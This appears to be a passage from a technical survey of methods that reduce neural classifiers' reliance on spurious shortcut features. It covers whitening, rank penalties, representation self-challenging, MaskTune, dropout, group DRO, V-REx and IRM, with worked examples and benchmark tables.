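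SD lost its advantage when 75% or fewer of the training images had a square. Plain training and replay then did best, presumably because the images without squares provided enough signal for the stable features. Tuning does not obviously explain this reversal, since Lesort searched more extensively for SD's settings than for those of the plain methods, and ran the search on data in which 75% of the images had squares. SD helped when every image had a square, a setting that Lesort considers rare in practice. Even in that setting, starting from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs without the squares, largely removed the problem.

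## Rank limits and whitening of learned features

Spectral decoupling penalises a network's outputs, although its name refers to the singular values in the theory behind it. Other methods act on the representation, the list of features that the last layer receives for each example. Some spread the variation in these features over more directions and others confine it to fewer, but papers report gains from both approaches.

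One can describe this variation by arranging the features of n examples in a matrix with one row per example and subtracting each column's mean. The singular values of this matrix measure how widely the examples spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The variance λ along a direction is its squared singular value divided by n − 1. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, a few directions account for most of the differences between examples. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

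### How scale changes a classifier's preference

Suppose two features both predict the label perfectly in training. The stable feature takes the values +1 and −1, and the shortcut takes the values +5 and −5. A linear classifier needs a margin of 1 on every example, so its weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{stable}}+5\,w_{\text{shortcut}}=1$$

The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives the stable feature a weight of 1/26 and the shortcut a weight of 5/26, so the shortcut supplies 25/26 of the margin, or 96%. Dividing the shortcut by 5 makes each feature supply half. Dividing it by 25 instead makes the stable feature supply 96%. Rescaling changes which feature the norm penalty favours without adding or removing information.

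Holstege and colleagues give the general rule for uncorrelated directions. If v is the classifier's weight on each direction after rescaling to unit variance, the sum of squared weights in the original units is

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Using a direction with variance 25 therefore costs a twenty-fifth as much as using one with variance 1.

### Whitening before a linear probe

Whitening removes this discount by centring the features, rotating them to uncorrelated directions and dividing each direction by its standard deviation, so that every variance λ becomes 1. Standardisation, a more common step, only gives each original feature unit variance. If 100 standardised features are all perfectly correlated with the background, they still form a single direction with variance 100.

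Whitening also makes the sum of squared weights proportional to the sum of squared margins, so the maximum-margin classifier minimises the squared margins while keeping every margin at 1 or above. This favours the equal margins that Puli and colleagues recommend, and explains why spectral decoupling has the same effect in a linear model. In a deep network the two methods differ, because the gradient of spectral decoupling reaches every layer, while whitening before a linear probe leaves the network unchanged.

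Holstege and colleagues analysed artificial data much like that in Puli and colleagues' linear task. In one experiment, the shortcut was five times larger than the stable feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. For these values, their theorem gives a whitened classifier in which the stable feature contributes about 0.97 to the output and the shortcut about 0.02, whatever the shortcut's scale. The result holds in the limit of many examples and even more noise features.

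In that setting, the whitened classifier has the same formula as the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly under squared error without whitening. Whitening therefore gives the same improvement over log-loss as switching to squared error, which still favoured the shortcut on Lim and colleagues' noisy clusters. Whitening can also fail when there are about as many features as examples, because some directions then have almost no variance and dividing by their standard deviation inflates noise. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with an estimator that adjusts each variance before the division.

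In their tests on real data, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT model on MultiNLI, then fitted a new linear classifier to the final features. They chose its weight penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, without group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over untreated features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

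By these figures, standardisation lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points, even though the classifier fitted to standardised features relied less on high-variance directions than the one fitted to untreated features. Relying less on those directions is therefore not enough to improve worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, whitening moved the classifier towards low-variance directions without a gain. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation, the shortcut in that dataset, may not be a simple feature and may even be needed for some correct answers.

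### Penalties on singular values

Whitening acts on finished features. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, instead change the features during training, by adding two penalties on the feature matrix Φ to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda_1\lVert\Phi\rVert_*+\lambda_2\lVert\Phi\rVert_F^2$$

In this formula, λ₁ and λ₂ are penalty strengths, not variances. The nuclear norm, marked with a star, is the sum of the singular values. The squared Frobenius norm, marked with an F, is the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm penalty shrinks every singular value by the same amount, which can reduce weak directions to zero, while the squared Frobenius penalty shrinks the largest values most. Singular values of 10 and 0 have the same nuclear norm as 5 and 5, but their squares add up to 100 instead of 50, so the squared Frobenius penalty favours the even split.

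Wen and colleagues intend the nuclear norm to remove shortcuts and the Frobenius norm to keep stable features that the nuclear norm would discard because they correlate with other features. They prove for linear regression that the combination keeps correlated features more readily than the nuclear norm alone. But the proof does not distinguish stable features from shortcuts, and a shortcut is by definition correlated with the label. In their simulation, adding the Frobenius norm reduced the share of stable features with zero weight from 49% to 35%, but also reduced the share of spurious features with zero weight from 68% to 56%. Error on an unseen domain fell only slightly, from 12.8 to 11.8.

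The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on real data. The ERM scores come from earlier papers.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| ERM + weight decay on the last layer | 78.9 | 44.8 | – |
| ERM + Frobenius norm | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
| ERM + nuclear norm | 78.8 | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| ERM + both norms | 79.8 | 52.6 | 60.5 |

On Waterbirds, ordinary weight decay accounts for almost all of the gain. All four regularised models had an average accuracy of 89% to 90%, compared with 97.1% for the borrowed baseline. This uniform gap may mean the runs differed in some other way, such as how the average weights the groups. Wen and colleagues stopped training at the best worst-group validation accuracy, so their method, as tested, uses group labels.

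The combination has a clearer advantage on CelebA, but this may not be because the network relies less on gender. As either penalty grew stronger, accuracy rose for blond men and women and fell for dark-haired men and women. When Wen and colleagues made dark-haired people rare in the training data instead of blond people, the trends reversed. The penalties thus seem to shift predictions towards the rarer class, which can improve accuracy for blond men without reducing the network's reliance on gender.

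### Using low rank to expose a shortcut

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, draw the opposite conclusion about compression. They measure effective rank, the entropy of the singular values after dividing each by their sum:

$$-\sum_i \bar{\sigma}_i \ln \bar{\sigma}_i$$

Effective rank, measured as the entropy (in natural logarithms) of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one, is 0.69 for two equal singular values and 0.30 for values of 10 and 1. In networks trained on Colored MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, effective rank fell as the spurious correlation grew stronger.

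The researchers then deliberately lowered the rank of the features with a loss that rewards correlation between them. On Waterbirds and both artificial datasets, accuracy fell much more on exceptions to the shortcut than on other examples. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct Colored MNIST images from the features. It recovered both digit and colour from ordinary features, but with low-rank features the digit became blurred and often turned into the one that usually had that colour.

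A network this dependent on the shortcut is useful for finding exceptions, because it misclassifies them. On Colored MNIST with 95% of images following the correlation, the low-rank classifier misclassified 96% of the exceptions in the training set. An ordinary classifier misclassified only 20%, because it had memorised the rest.

The self-supervised version trains two encoders with SimCLR, adding the low-rank loss to one of them. A linear classifier on the low-rank encoder identifies likely exceptions to the shortcut, and a second classifier, on the ordinary encoder, gives those examples more weight. Park and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with gender as the label and age as the shortcut.

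| Method | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 36.4% |
| SimCLR with the low-rank loss | 26.6% |
| SimCLR, with more weight on its own errors | 53.0% |
| Both encoders | 59.5% |

The low-rank loss alone hurt performance. Most of the improvement came from reweighting, and the low-rank encoder added 6.5 points by identifying better examples to reweight. The scores may be somewhat high because Park and colleagues selected models by their test accuracy on the exceptions.

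### Limiting the rank of a correction

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues leave the representation as it is and restrict only how the classifier may change. Their method, MARLA, first trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data. On the other 20%, it gives each example a weight proportional to

$$e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$$

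where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With γ = 3, a confident error counts about 20 times as much as a confident correct answer. MARLA then finds the k directions in which the weighted examples vary most, and adds a correction to the logits f(x):

$$f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the representation, V_k contains the chosen directions, and A is a small matrix that starts at zero and is the only learned part. In a two-class task, any linear correction has rank at most two, so the restriction to k directions is the important constraint.

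The success of a correction depends on which directions it uses as well as how many. Gourabathina and colleagues built an artificial task in which each of K minority groups required its own direction. Corrections along the directions of highest ordinary variance gave no improvement at any rank k, because those directions mostly captured nuisance variation and the majority's feature. With the error-based weights, worst-group accuracy recovered once k reached K.

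Gourabathina and colleagues also compared MARLA with retraining the whole last layer, without group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 69.1% for ERM, 82.0% for full retraining and 90.1% for MARLA's restricted update. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the figures were 41.7%, 56.4% and 75.3%. Full retraining had a standard deviation of 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 9.1 on CheXpert, compared with 0.1 and 0.4 for MARLA, which suggests that the restriction makes fitting on limited data more stable. As they acknowledge, MARLA cannot supply a stable feature that the representation lacks.

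### Why compression and spreading can both help

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the methods compress different things. Park and colleagues compress an auxiliary encoder to make it worse, and MARLA compresses a correction. Only Elastic Representation compresses the features used for the final predictions, and it has the weakest evidence of reducing the use of shortcuts. Its penalties also measure something different from effective rank, since halving every singular value halves the nuclear norm but leaves effective rank unchanged. On Colored MNIST, Park and colleagues found that the nuclear norm hardly changed with the strength of the spurious correlation.

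Whether compression removes the shortcut or the stable feature depends on which has more variance. None of these papers measures this directly on natural images, but their results provide some indirect evidence.

| Experiment | Likely position of the shortcut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening, artificial data | High variance | The design makes the shortcut five times larger |
| Whitening, Waterbirds and CelebA | Probably high variance | Accuracy rises when the classifier uses lower-variance directions |
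| Whitening, MultiNLI | Unclear | The same change gives no gain |
| Elastic Representation | Unknown | The penalties mainly shift predictions between classes on CelebA |
| Low-rank encoder, Colored MNIST | Probably high variance | Compression keeps colour and blurs the digit |
| MARLA, artificial data | High variance for the majority's feature | Ordinary high-variance directions do not help minority groups |

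In the contrastive model of Hamidieh and colleagues, the shortcut can also be the stronger feature, in which case a rank limit that allows only one feature removes the class feature. Decorrelating the features during training is not a reliable remedy either. Park and colleagues report that it did not reduce the bias of SimCLR.

### Large learning rates and compressibility

Raising the learning rate can also make a network easier to compress and less reliant on shortcuts, without any penalty on its features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at a range of learning rates, mostly until they fitted the training data perfectly. On a ten-class Colored MNIST in which 2.5% of training images broke the correlation, a ResNet-18's accuracy on test images without the correlation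 ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, with larger learning rates giving higher accuracy. A small fully connected network's accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1%. A pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

The networks trained at high learning rates also kept more of their accuracy after whole neurons or filters were pruned, and a small share of their activations carried most of the representation. Neither property implies low rank. If each example activates a single neuron of its own, the feature matrix is as sparse as it can be without empty rows, but all its singular values can be equal. Sparse activations are also unlikely to cause the robustness, because some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy but too low to increase sparsity.

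Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the logits grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut, so it makes confident errors on the exceptions, where the shortcut fails. Suppose a two-class dataset has 2.5% exceptions. If the margin is +1 on ordinary examples and −1 on exceptions, the exceptions supply about 6.5% of the total gradient magnitude. At margins of +4 and −4, they supply 58%, as if they had been given more weight. In the experiments, networks in which the exceptions' share of the loss peaked higher during training were also more accurate on test data without the correlation.

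This account conflicts with Puli and colleagues' suggestion that high learning rates help by keeping margins similar. On Colored MNIST and a dataset of paired digits, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks relied more on the shortcut at low learning rates, even though the losses on ordinary examples and exceptions were closer together than at high rates.

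## Dropping the most predictive features

During training, representation self-challenging (RSC) finds the parts of a network's representation that most support the correct answer, sets them to zero, and trains the network to predict the answer from the rest. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* for use on unseen domains. They compare the network to a child who notices that the cats in a picture book have chubby faces, and who learns about ears and body size only when asked for further differences. RSC needs no group or environment labels and adds no weights to the network.

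### Locate, mute and update

Let z be the representation of an image and h_y(z) the score that the last layers give to the correct class y. RSC first locates the most predictive features by calculating the gradient

$$g=\frac{\partial h_y(z)}{\partial z}$$

A feature has a large gradient if a small increase in it would raise the correct class's score a lot. RSC then mutes the features with the largest gradients by multiplying z by a mask:

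$$\tilde z_i=m_i z_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g_i\ge q_p\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

RSC sets the threshold q_p so that the top p per cent of features reach it. Finally, it computes the usual classification loss from the muted representation and updates the whole network.

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels at each position. The spatial version of RSC averages the gradients over the channels and mutes whole positions, while the channel version averages them over the positions and mutes whole channels. Huang and colleagues settled on muting a third of the features (about 16 positions or 170 channels) in a third of the images in each batch. They applied each version with a probability of 50%.

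The network's pooling layer complicates both versions. A ResNet-18 averages each channel over the 49 positions before its final linear layer, so the gradient for a channel with classifier weight w is w/49 at every position. All 49 positions then get the same score, so the spatial version cannot rank them. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, identifies this problem with the plain spatial version and reports that the official code avoids it by taking gradients from an earlier convolutional layer. For the channel version, the same calculation implies that RSC mutes the channels with the largest classifier weights for the correct class, whether or not they are active in the image.

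### What the generalisation bound assumes

Huang and colleagues support RSC with a bound on generalisation error. It treats the representation as fixed and considers only the layers above it:

$$L(\hat\theta;S)-L(\theta^{*};D)\le(2\xi+1)\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\ln(2|\Theta|)+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

The left side compares the trained classifier's error on the training distribution S with the error that the best classifier for S makes on a new distribution D. On the right, |Θ| is the number of possible classifiers and n is the number of training examples. The quantity ξ is an upper bound on how much muting changes the best classifier's error on S. The whole inequality holds with probability 1 − δ.

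The bound assumes two classes and a finite set of classifiers. It also assumes that a single classifier is optimal on every distribution of interest, which excludes informative shortcuts such as colour in Colored MNIST. Finally, it assumes that all distributions share the same stable features, and that their other features vary arbitrarily but average out across distributions. The proof therefore treats the difference between a classifier's errors on S and D as a random deviation with mean zero. When a correlation reverses, however, the difference is systematic, because every classifier that relies on the shortcut gets worse.

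The bound depends mostly on these assumptions. Since ξ is a difference between two error rates, it cannot exceed 1, and the factor 2ξ + 1 lies between 1 and 3. With enough data, the bound approaches zero even if muting has a large effect.

A second result is that if muting increases the loss and the learning rate is small, the gap between the loss with and without muting shrinks at every training step. On PACS, the measured gap shrank steadily after the first epoch. But a small gap shows only that the network can do without the muted features, which could be because it learned a stable feature or because it stored the same shortcut in more places.

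### Ablations on PACS

Huang and colleagues compared ways of choosing what to drop, using a ResNet-18 on PACS and the best settings they found for each method.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.94% | 70.59% |
| Random dropping | 81.22% | 74.39% |
| Dropping by activation | 82.91% | 76.65% |
| Adversarial dropout | 83.07% | 75.86% |
| Dropping by gradient (RSC) | 85.15% | 80.85% |

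Dropping features at random gave about a quarter of RSC's gain over ordinary training. Sketches accounted for about half of RSC's total gain, while accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 96.28% to 95.99%. The spatial version alone reached 84.17% accuracy. With half the images in each batch affected, accuracy was 82.84% when RSC muted about a seventh of the features, 83.95% when it muted a third and 81.97% when it muted two-thirds.

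Huang and colleagues chose these settings by accuracy on the held-out styles, so their final figure of 85.15% is probably too high. Schmidt ran the official RSC code five times for each style and got an average of 83.1%, with no run reaching the published figure. That average is only 0.2 points above the published result for dropping by activation, although that result might also fall in a rerun.

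### Results when correlations shift

The ablations concern unseen styles, so they do not show whether RSC reduces reliance on a shortcut. Ye and colleagues tested RSC under both kinds of shift using the same protocol. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors.

| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | RSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 82.8 ± 0.4 |
| Office-Home | Diversity | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 62.9 ± 0.4 |
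| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 43.6 ± 0.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 94.9 ± 0.2 |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 28.6 ± 1.5 |
| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 85.9 ± 0.2 |
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 74.3 ± 1.9 |

Terra Incognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras at different locations. In this version of NICO, a classifier must distinguish animals from vehicles. Settings such as snow or grass appear with one class in training and mostly with the other in testing.

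RSC's gain on PACS was 1.3 points, compared with 5.2 in the original paper. Under correlation shift, it did slightly worse than ERM on two datasets and better on NICO, though the error ranges on NICO overlap. In a separate test on ImageNet-V2, which has a high estimated correlation shift, RSC scored 28.3% and ERM 32.4%.

The deficits of about a point on Colored MNIST and CelebA could come from the random choice of settings rather than from any harm done by muting. Ye and colleagues let the share of muted features and the share of affected images vary between 0 and 50%, so their search included settings close to ERM. However, they selected the settings for these two datasets on data from the test distribution, which should have favoured any amount of muting that helped, and the search evidently found none.

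### Colour and shape

A simplified version of Colored MNIST suggests why. Suppose the network has one unit for each colour and one for each digit group, low and high. Each unit is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. The red and low-digit units count towards label A, and the green and high-digit units count towards label B. Without muting, the best weights are the log-odds of the two features, 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape.

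For an image with label A, the red unit has the largest gradient, so RSC mutes it. In the 85% of images whose colour fits the label, the network must then rely on shape. In the other 15%, the red unit is already 0 and muting it changes nothing, while the green unit still counts towards the wrong label. If RSC does this in a random third of the images, colour helps in 56.7% of all images and misleads in 15%, so the best weight for colour becomes

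$$\ln\frac{0.567}{0.15}\approx 1.33$$

The best weight for shape is still 1.10. RSC mutes nothing at test time, so the prediction still follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict, and test accuracy is 10%, the same as without muting. Shape would outweigh colour only if RSC muted colour in more than 47% of the images. Shape would then have the largest gradient, and RSC would start muting shape instead.

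RSC selects features by how strongly they support the correct label in training, but a feature that does so in training may not in other domains. A real network can also store colour in many units, so muting a third of them may leave enough to identify the colour. The weight on colour would then fall even less than in the example.

RSC is more likely to help when the stable feature determines the label. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 images fit the background rule, and the training signal for the bird fell from 50 to 9.5 once a network had learned only the background. If RSC mutes the background in a third of the images, about 32 of the 95 have a margin of 0 and contribute 0.5 each. This raises the total signal to about 25, so muting partly reverses gradient starvation. In a real photograph, however, water may fill most of the 49 positions, and muting 16 of them would leave much of it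 visible.

This is only a possible explanation, because neither Huang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues measured how much a network trained with RSC uses colour, for instance by showing it coloured images without digits. It could also apply to CelebA. In Ye and colleagues' version, gender agrees with the hair label in 94% of the training images, which may make gender informative for a network that cannot always recognise blond hair. But the setting agrees with the label in 96% of the NICO training images, and RSC still scored higher than ERM on NICO.

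### Masking the input after a first round of training

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) drops regions of the image instead of internal features. It first trains a network fully with ERM. For each training image, it then computes a heat map of how much each region contributed to the network's prediction, and blacks out the regions that score more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. Finally, it trains the network on the masked images for a single epoch at a low learning rate, because longer training or a higher rate made the network forget what it had learned.

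The table shows worst-group accuracy. MaskTune used no group labels, either in training or in model selection.

| Method | CelebA | Corrected Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.2% | 80.8 ± 1.3% |
| MaskTune | 78.0 ± 1.2% | 86.4 ± 1.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | – | 89.3 ± 3.1% |

The large gain on CelebA is partly due to a weak baseline taken from earlier work. Puli and colleagues' ERM model reached 57.5% without group labels, and measured against that, the gain would fall from about 31 points to about 20. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%, so some of the gain may also come from predicting blond hair, the rarer class, more often.

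Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed Waterbirds images whose backgrounds contained other birds, and corrected mislabelled species. ERM scored 80.8% on the corrected data, up from the published 60%. They attribute the rise to these corrections, although different training settings may also have contributed. MaskTune's gain of 5.6 points over ERM is more reliable, since they ran both methods on the corrected data.

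To test whether the choice of region matters, one experiment compared MaskTune with a version that masked random regions. A small blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the digits from 0 to 4 and 1% of those from 5 to 9. MaskTune was far more accurate, both on images without squares and on images where the squares appeared only with the digits from 5 to 9. On the Background Challenge, a set of ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.6% with random backgrounds and from 85.6% to 88.1% with no background. On unaltered images, it fell from 96.3% to 95.6%.

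These shortcuts suit the method because they occupy different parts of the image from the stable feature, so a mask can cover a face and leave the hair visible. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour and shape share the same pixels, so a mask that hides one hides the other. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that MaskTune may fail if the shortcut is a faint change to every pixel, such as a tint added by a camera.

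MaskTune also masks whatever the first network used, including the stable feature. The paper's theory does not distinguish stable features from shortcuts. It assumes that training always finds the least complex model that fits the data, which implies that a model that also fits the masked images must be at least as complex as the first. Any extra complexity could come from a second shortcut, and masking part of an image cannot remove every shortcut. On Waterbirds, for example, Lim and colleagues found that the large share of landbirds acts as another shortcut, since early in training the model labels every image a landbird.

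### Very high dropout during fine-tuning

Dropout sets random units to zero during training, so it doesn't have to identify the predictive ones. *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) applies dropout at a rate of about 90% to the last representation of a pretrained network. Training from scratch at such a rate is practically impossible, but fine-tuning is possible because it makes only small changes to the weights.

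They argue that ordinary training keeps a feature only if it reduces the loss when all the others are present. Some discarded features would help if only a few others were available. Randomly dropping nine-tenths of the units leaves only a few features available at a time, so training keeps more of these features, and some may be useful on new data.

On PACS with a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.5%. Average accuracy on unseen domains across four datasets rose from 72.0% to 74.0%, which was higher than with ensembles or weight averaging. With a large vision transformer, the average rose from 70.5% to 71.4%. Zhang and Bottou selected hyperparameters on data from the training domains, so the gains do not depend on access to the test domain.

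None of these datasets tests correlation shift, and the argument for dropout does not apply to it. Zhang and Bottou illustrate the argument with a network that depends on one feature, which is then missing at test time. A network that spreads its weight over many features is less affected by losing one. Under correlation shift, the shortcut is still present but points to the wrong label, so giving it weight does harm.

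In linear regression, dropout at rate r has the same effect on average as a penalty of r/(1 − r) on the squared weights, if all features have a mean square of 1. In the earlier example, a stable feature equals the label and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Without dropout, their weights are 1 and 0. At a dropout rate of 90%, the penalty is 9 and the weights are about 0.093 and 0.082, so the shortcut is almost as influential as the stable feature. If the stable feature is missing at test time, the model can still use the shortcut. If the shortcut reverses, it cancels most of the stable feature's contribution, and a little noise is enough to cause errors.

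### Choosing units by other criteria

In *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach to RSC and target the least activated units. They assume that these units are the least relevant to the class and therefore the most likely to contain spurious correlations, so during training they swap the units' values between images of the same class. Adding this step to their classifier, which describes each class by several clusters of features, raised its accuracy on PACS from 82.39% to 83.44%. The gain was only 0.34 points without a separate component that balances the clusters.

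They tested the method only on unseen domains, and there is reason to doubt it would help under correlation shift. If 95% of waterbirds have water behind them, 95% still will after background values are exchanged among them. The exchange breaks the link between the background and other features within a class, but leaves the link between the background and the label intact.

A classifier's mistakes contain information about shortcuts that predictive strength alone lacks. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, compare each unit's activation on images of a class that a trained network gets wrong with its activation on those it gets right:

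$$\delta_i=\operatorname{median}(\text{wrong})-\operatorname{median}(\text{right})$$

NeuronTune identifies units that are more active on misclassified examples of a class than on correctly classified ones, such as a unit that responds to land and is more active on misclassified waterbirds. It sets these units to zero and refits the last layer, without group labels. In the linear model that Zheng and colleagues analyse, this leaves the weight on the shortcut unchanged and moves the weight on the stable feature closer to its best value.

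*UNMASK* (2026) applies a related test to text classifiers. It selects examples that contain a suspected cue but lack the label associated with it, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the cue is absent. It then uses altered texts to test only the cues that pass.

Both tests show that a classifier relies on a feature in cases where it leads to wrong predictions, but this does not prove that the feature is unstable. In Colored MNIST, a network that used only shape would misclassify exactly the quarter of images where shape does not match the label, so both tests could flag shape as the shortcut.

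*Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) still uses strength to identify shortcuts. It fits a logistic regression to the raw input features and treats those with disproportionately large weights as shortcuts. The method relies on the assumption that shortcuts are simple and linear while the true relations are more complex. It would also treat a stable feature as a shortcut if that feature were simple and strong.

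Whether a method can remove a shortcut without damaging the stable feature also depends on how the network represents them. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports that suppressing a shortcut in a trained network gives better results on Waterbirds and MetaShift than on CelebA. Plots of the representations show the shortcut fairly well separated from other features in the first two datasets and more intertwined with them in CelebA.

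### Dropping and memorisation

Muting units might also help by disrupting memorisation. In the maximum-margin account, a network can keep its shortcut because it memorises the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) suggests that a few units contribute heavily to this memorisation. In its experiment on a trained network, zeroing up to three units with the largest gradients changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96% in minority groups but by at most 2.15% in majority groups. The experiment does not show whether muting such units during training would make the network learn the stable feature.

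*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) finds memorised examples by perturbing the training images after training and checking which predictions change. The reasoning is that a network fits exceptions individually, and therefore less robustly than examples that follow a shared rule. The perturbation only identifies the exceptions, and the improvement comes from a second round of training that gives them more weight. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the second round used true group labels.

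## Penalties and weights that use environment or group labels

A training method can use environment labels to distinguish a shortcut from a stable feature by comparing how well each predicts the label in different environments. Muting the most predictive features cannot make this distinction, because both kinds of feature can predict the label well in training.

The table shows the error rate and average cross-entropy loss of a classifier that uses only colour or only shape in Colored MNIST, with its confidence fitted to the pooled training data. Shape's 25% error comes from the label noise.

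| Environment | Colour only, error | Colour only, loss | Shape only, error | Shape only, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 20% | 0.51 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Training 2 | 10% | 0.34 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Test | 90% | 1.72 | 25% | 0.56 |

Colour has the lower loss in both training environments, so ERM on the pooled data favours it. The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its loss differs between the environments, while shape's does not.

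### Training on the worst group

Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;R_g(\theta)$$

Here R_g is the average loss in group g and θ denotes the network's weights. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps an importance weight for each group. This importance weight increases exponentially with the loss on an example from the group, and the algorithm then rescales all the importance weights to sum to 1. It scales each gradient step by the importance weight of the example's group.

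The result depends on the choice of groups. If each environment is a group, a colour-only classifier has a worst-group error rate of 20% and a shape-only classifier has one of 25%, so group DRO still favours colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports a test accuracy of 22.3% for this version, slightly above ERM's 17.1%. If the groups are instead the four combinations of colour and label, the colour-only classifier gets every image wrong in two of them, while the shape-only classifier has an error rate of 25% in all four. Group DRO then favours shape, but someone must first identify colour as the shortcut and label it.

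Group labels also do little if the network can memorise its training data. With standard regularisation, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as ERM. Both networks fitted every training group almost perfectly, so no group had a high loss for group DRO to reduce. Much stronger weight decay raised group DRO's score to 86.7%.

Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight is simpler, but it does not account for how hard each group is to fit. On MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with fixed weights and 77.7% with group DRO. The fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

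### Equalising losses with V-REx

V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, adds a penalty on the variance of the losses across environments:

$$\sum_e R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\ldots,R_m)$$

With β = 0, this is ordinary training on the sum of the environments' losses. A large β can lead to a higher loss in the easier environment, because training also tries to bring the losses closer together. If a classifier can use only one of the two features in Colored MNIST, using shape gives a lower objective than using colour once β exceeds about 90.

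Equal losses at two strengths of the correlation are enough to guarantee equal losses at every strength, provided that nothing else changes between environments. Let e be the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label. The average loss of any fixed classifier is then

$$(1-e)\,L_{\text{agree}}+e\,L_{\text{disagree}}$$

The expected loss is linear in e, so a classifier with the same loss at e = 10% and 20% also has that loss at 90%. The colour-only classifier's loss rises from 0.34 at 10% to 0.51 at 20%, and reaches 1.72 in the test environment, where e is 90%.

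Group DRO over environments protects only against mixtures of them, here values of e between 10% and 20%. A related method, minimax REx, also allows negative weights. Weighting the environment with e = 20% by 8 and the one with e = 10% by −7 gives 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the value of e in the test environment.

### IRM and the shared classifier

IRM looks for a representation on which one final classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Checking this exactly would require fitting a separate classifier for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, which multiplies the logit f by a dummy factor w, fixed at 1, and measures whether any environment would benefit from changing it:

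$$\sum_e R_e(f)+\lambda\sum_e\left(\left.\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

A colour-only classifier fitted to the pooled data is 85% confident. This is too high for the first environment, where it is right 80% of the time, and too low for the second, where it is right 90% of the time. The derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty is positive. A shape-only classifier with 75% confidence is calibrated in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

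IRM and V-REx score about equally on the standard Colored MNIST, but they behave differently when the amount of noise varies between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which y equals a cause x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and x₂ equals y plus noise of variance 1. If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, predicting y from x₁ alone gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, while using x₂ as the prediction gives 1 in both. V-REx therefore favours x₂, an effect of y whose relation to y may change elsewhere. IRM penalises x₂ because its best multiplier is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, whereas the best multiplier for x₁ is 1 in both.

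This tolerance of noise does not extend to classification when the rate of label noise differs between environments. If shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other, the two environments would need different levels of confidence, and IRM would penalise the use of shape as well.

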